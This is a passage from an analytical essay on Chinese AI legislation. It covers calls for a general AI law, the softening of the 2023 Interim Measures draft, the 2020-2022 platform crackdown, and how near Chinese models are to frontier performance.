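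Cao Jingrui (曹晶瑞, 2026) reports in *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* that Yu Fei, a vice president of China University of Political Science and Law, called for systematic legislation at a seminar in Beijing in late 2026. Yu said that scattered rules, inconsistent standards and unclear responsibilities add to companies' compliance burdens. Yu also said that each company's liability should match its conduct and its capacity for control, a principle close to Xue's. At the same seminar, the competition scholar Huang Yong stressed that regulation should respect innovation and the market, which is compatible with Yu's proposal.

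Several other people in or close to government have called for legislation:

- In December 2025 Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser and another vice president of Yu's university, argued for advancing AI legislation in the official newspaper Legal Daily, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025).
- In January 2026 a national political adviser surnamed Zhang told China Daily that China needs a dedicated AI law because current rules lack coordinated oversight. Zhang has submitted proposals on AI for three years running.
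- In autumn 2026 Yang Xiangbin, who heads the Justice Ministry's public legal services bureau, called for progress on AI-related legislation, as Chen Lu (陈璐, 2026) reports in *司法部杨向斌*.

Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, made the most urgent appeal, saying on 20 September 2026 that China should speed up work on a basic AI law. According to Chen Bin (陈彬, 2026) in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*, Li wants rules on how agents identify themselves, who authorises them, what records they leave and how people control them, because AI systems now act in the world as well as process information.

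Some harms are also hard to undo. A court can order a company to correct a false answer about a university campus, but nobody can recall a model after its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make it work. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argues that China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage, but that regulation could fall behind the technology, leading to accidents.

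This is a good reason to impose early duties, such as testing a dangerous model before its release, where the harm would be lasting, but it does not justify them for every chatbot. A general law would address the complaint about scattered rules only if it replaced or coordinated those rules. Otherwise, companies would have one more law to comply with.

### The softened draft of 2023

The history of the Interim Measures offers some evidence for both sides. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft on 11 April 2023, and the final text was considerably milder. The comparison below draws on Kawashima and on *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (Han Kun Law Offices, 2023), which marks up the changes.

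| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of outputs | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy, depending on the type of service |
| Training data | Providers guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Prohibited outputs | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Providers must correct the problem promptly, with no fixed deadline |
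| Excessive reliance on AI | Duty to protect all users | Duty to protect minors |
| Research and internal use | No express exemption | Exempt if the public in China has no access |
| Fines set by the Measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though other statutes still impose fines |

Read literally, the draft's accuracy rule would have banned every model of the time, since all of them sometimes invented facts. About two weeks after the draft was published, Baidu vice president Wu Mengyi objected at a conference that the rule conflicted with how the technology works, and proposed that early regulation focus on illegal uses instead. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, made a similar criticism.

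On 28 April the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to general-purpose AI, an environment for innovation and the prevention of risks. The Cyberspace Administration approved the revised text on 23 May and published it in July with six other agencies. Kawashima infers that AI companies and other parts of the government had objected to a draft written by the officials who manage public opinion. The timing and the additional signatories fit this explanation but do not prove it.

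The episode supports the fear that early rules target the wrong things. But the agencies corrected the worst mistakes in six weeks, before the Measures took effect. Statutes change much more slowly. The E-Commerce Law, passed in 2018, reached a draft revision only in 2026. This suggests that technical requirements belong in departmental rules, and that a general AI law should only set out principles and divide responsibilities.

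The final text still kept the filing duty, the safety assessment and the requirement to uphold "socialist core values". Under a technical document that in practice guides the Measures' application, a provider may not train on a data source if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful information. Angela Zhang finds that the Measures and similar local rules give the public little protection and mainly inform and coordinate the industry. The revision relaxed several duties that would have helped users but preserved most of the political controls, so the number of duties dropped is a poor guide to how well the remaining ones protect people.

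### From tolerance to a crackdown on platforms

China's treatment of internet platforms shows what can happen when regulators wait. Gao Wei (高薇), a colleague of Xue's at Peking University, writes in *平台监管的新公用事业理论* that China had almost never effectively enforced antitrust law against internet companies before the recent tightening. Gao would now regulate the largest platforms partly as public utilities and require them not to discriminate.

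The change came at the end of 2020, when the leadership decided to strengthen antitrust enforcement and prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital". In 2021 the authorities took action against Alibaba, Tencent and the delivery company Meituan. Wang Xianlin and Fang Xiang (王先林 and 方翔, 2021) warned in *平台经济领域反垄断的趋势、挑战与应对* that regulation should not swing from too loose to too strict. By spring 2022 the government was easing its campaign. Kawashima attributes the reversal to a weak stock market, which the crackdown had helped to depress, and to the economic damage from the zero-Covid policy.

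Supporters of early regulation can argue that steady enforcement from the start would have made the crackdown unnecessary. This argument is incomplete, because China already had an antitrust law and, from 2019, the E-Commerce Law, but mostly failed to enforce them against platforms. An AI law could have the same problem if the authorities applied it only during campaigns. Opponents of early regulation can point to the damage that followed when the state did intervene, but their argument is hard to assess because the pandemic controls hurt the economy at the same time.

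### How close Chinese models are to the leaders

Chinese models did not fall far behind after the Interim Measures took effect, which suggests that advance regulation did not cripple Chinese AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights. According to press coverage that Kawashima cites, R1 performed about as well as o1, a reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.

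This refutes the claim that the Interim Measures made near-frontier work impossible. It does not show that the rules are harmless, because nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, which should widen the gap. Public money should narrow it, and Kawashima reports that Shenzhen alone announced an AI fund of 100 billion yuan. The Interim Measures also exempt models that the public cannot use, so a laboratory can train and test a model before most of the duties apply.

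Comparing countries has the same difficulty. In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (凌斌 and 马润艺, 2025), also at Peking University, describe American regulation as that of a night watchman and Chinese and British regulation as a "companion" style of supervision. But these countries also differ in access to chips, investment and market size, so ranking their best models would not isolate the effect of regulation.

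The best model's performance also gives little evidence of how regulation affects small companies, because benchmarks don't include products that start-ups abandoned when they could not afford the safety assessment. Better evidence would be how long filings take, how many companies give up, and whether new companies enter services with heavy duties less often than similar services without them.

### The AI law in late 2026

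China has no general AI law and has published no official draft. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. The NPC included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

By 2024, the mainstream view among academics was that China should legislate on AI faster, according to the editors of *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), although the law's aims and specific rules remained in dispute. Scholars have also written their own drafts of an AI law. The Model AI Law, a project led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a national AI office and require licences for activities on a "negative list". Its second version, from April 2024, states that the law's main purpose is to promote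 AI, and adds tax relief and special AI zones.

A rival draft of March 2024 has 96 articles and puts even more weight on industrial development, with provisions on computing infrastructure, open-source software and subsidies. Cheng Ying's institute took part in the drafting, so criticizing the 2023 rules did not mean opposing a law. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, the translation of this draft by Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues, would let developers train models on copyrighted works in most cases. The Supreme People's Court left that question open.
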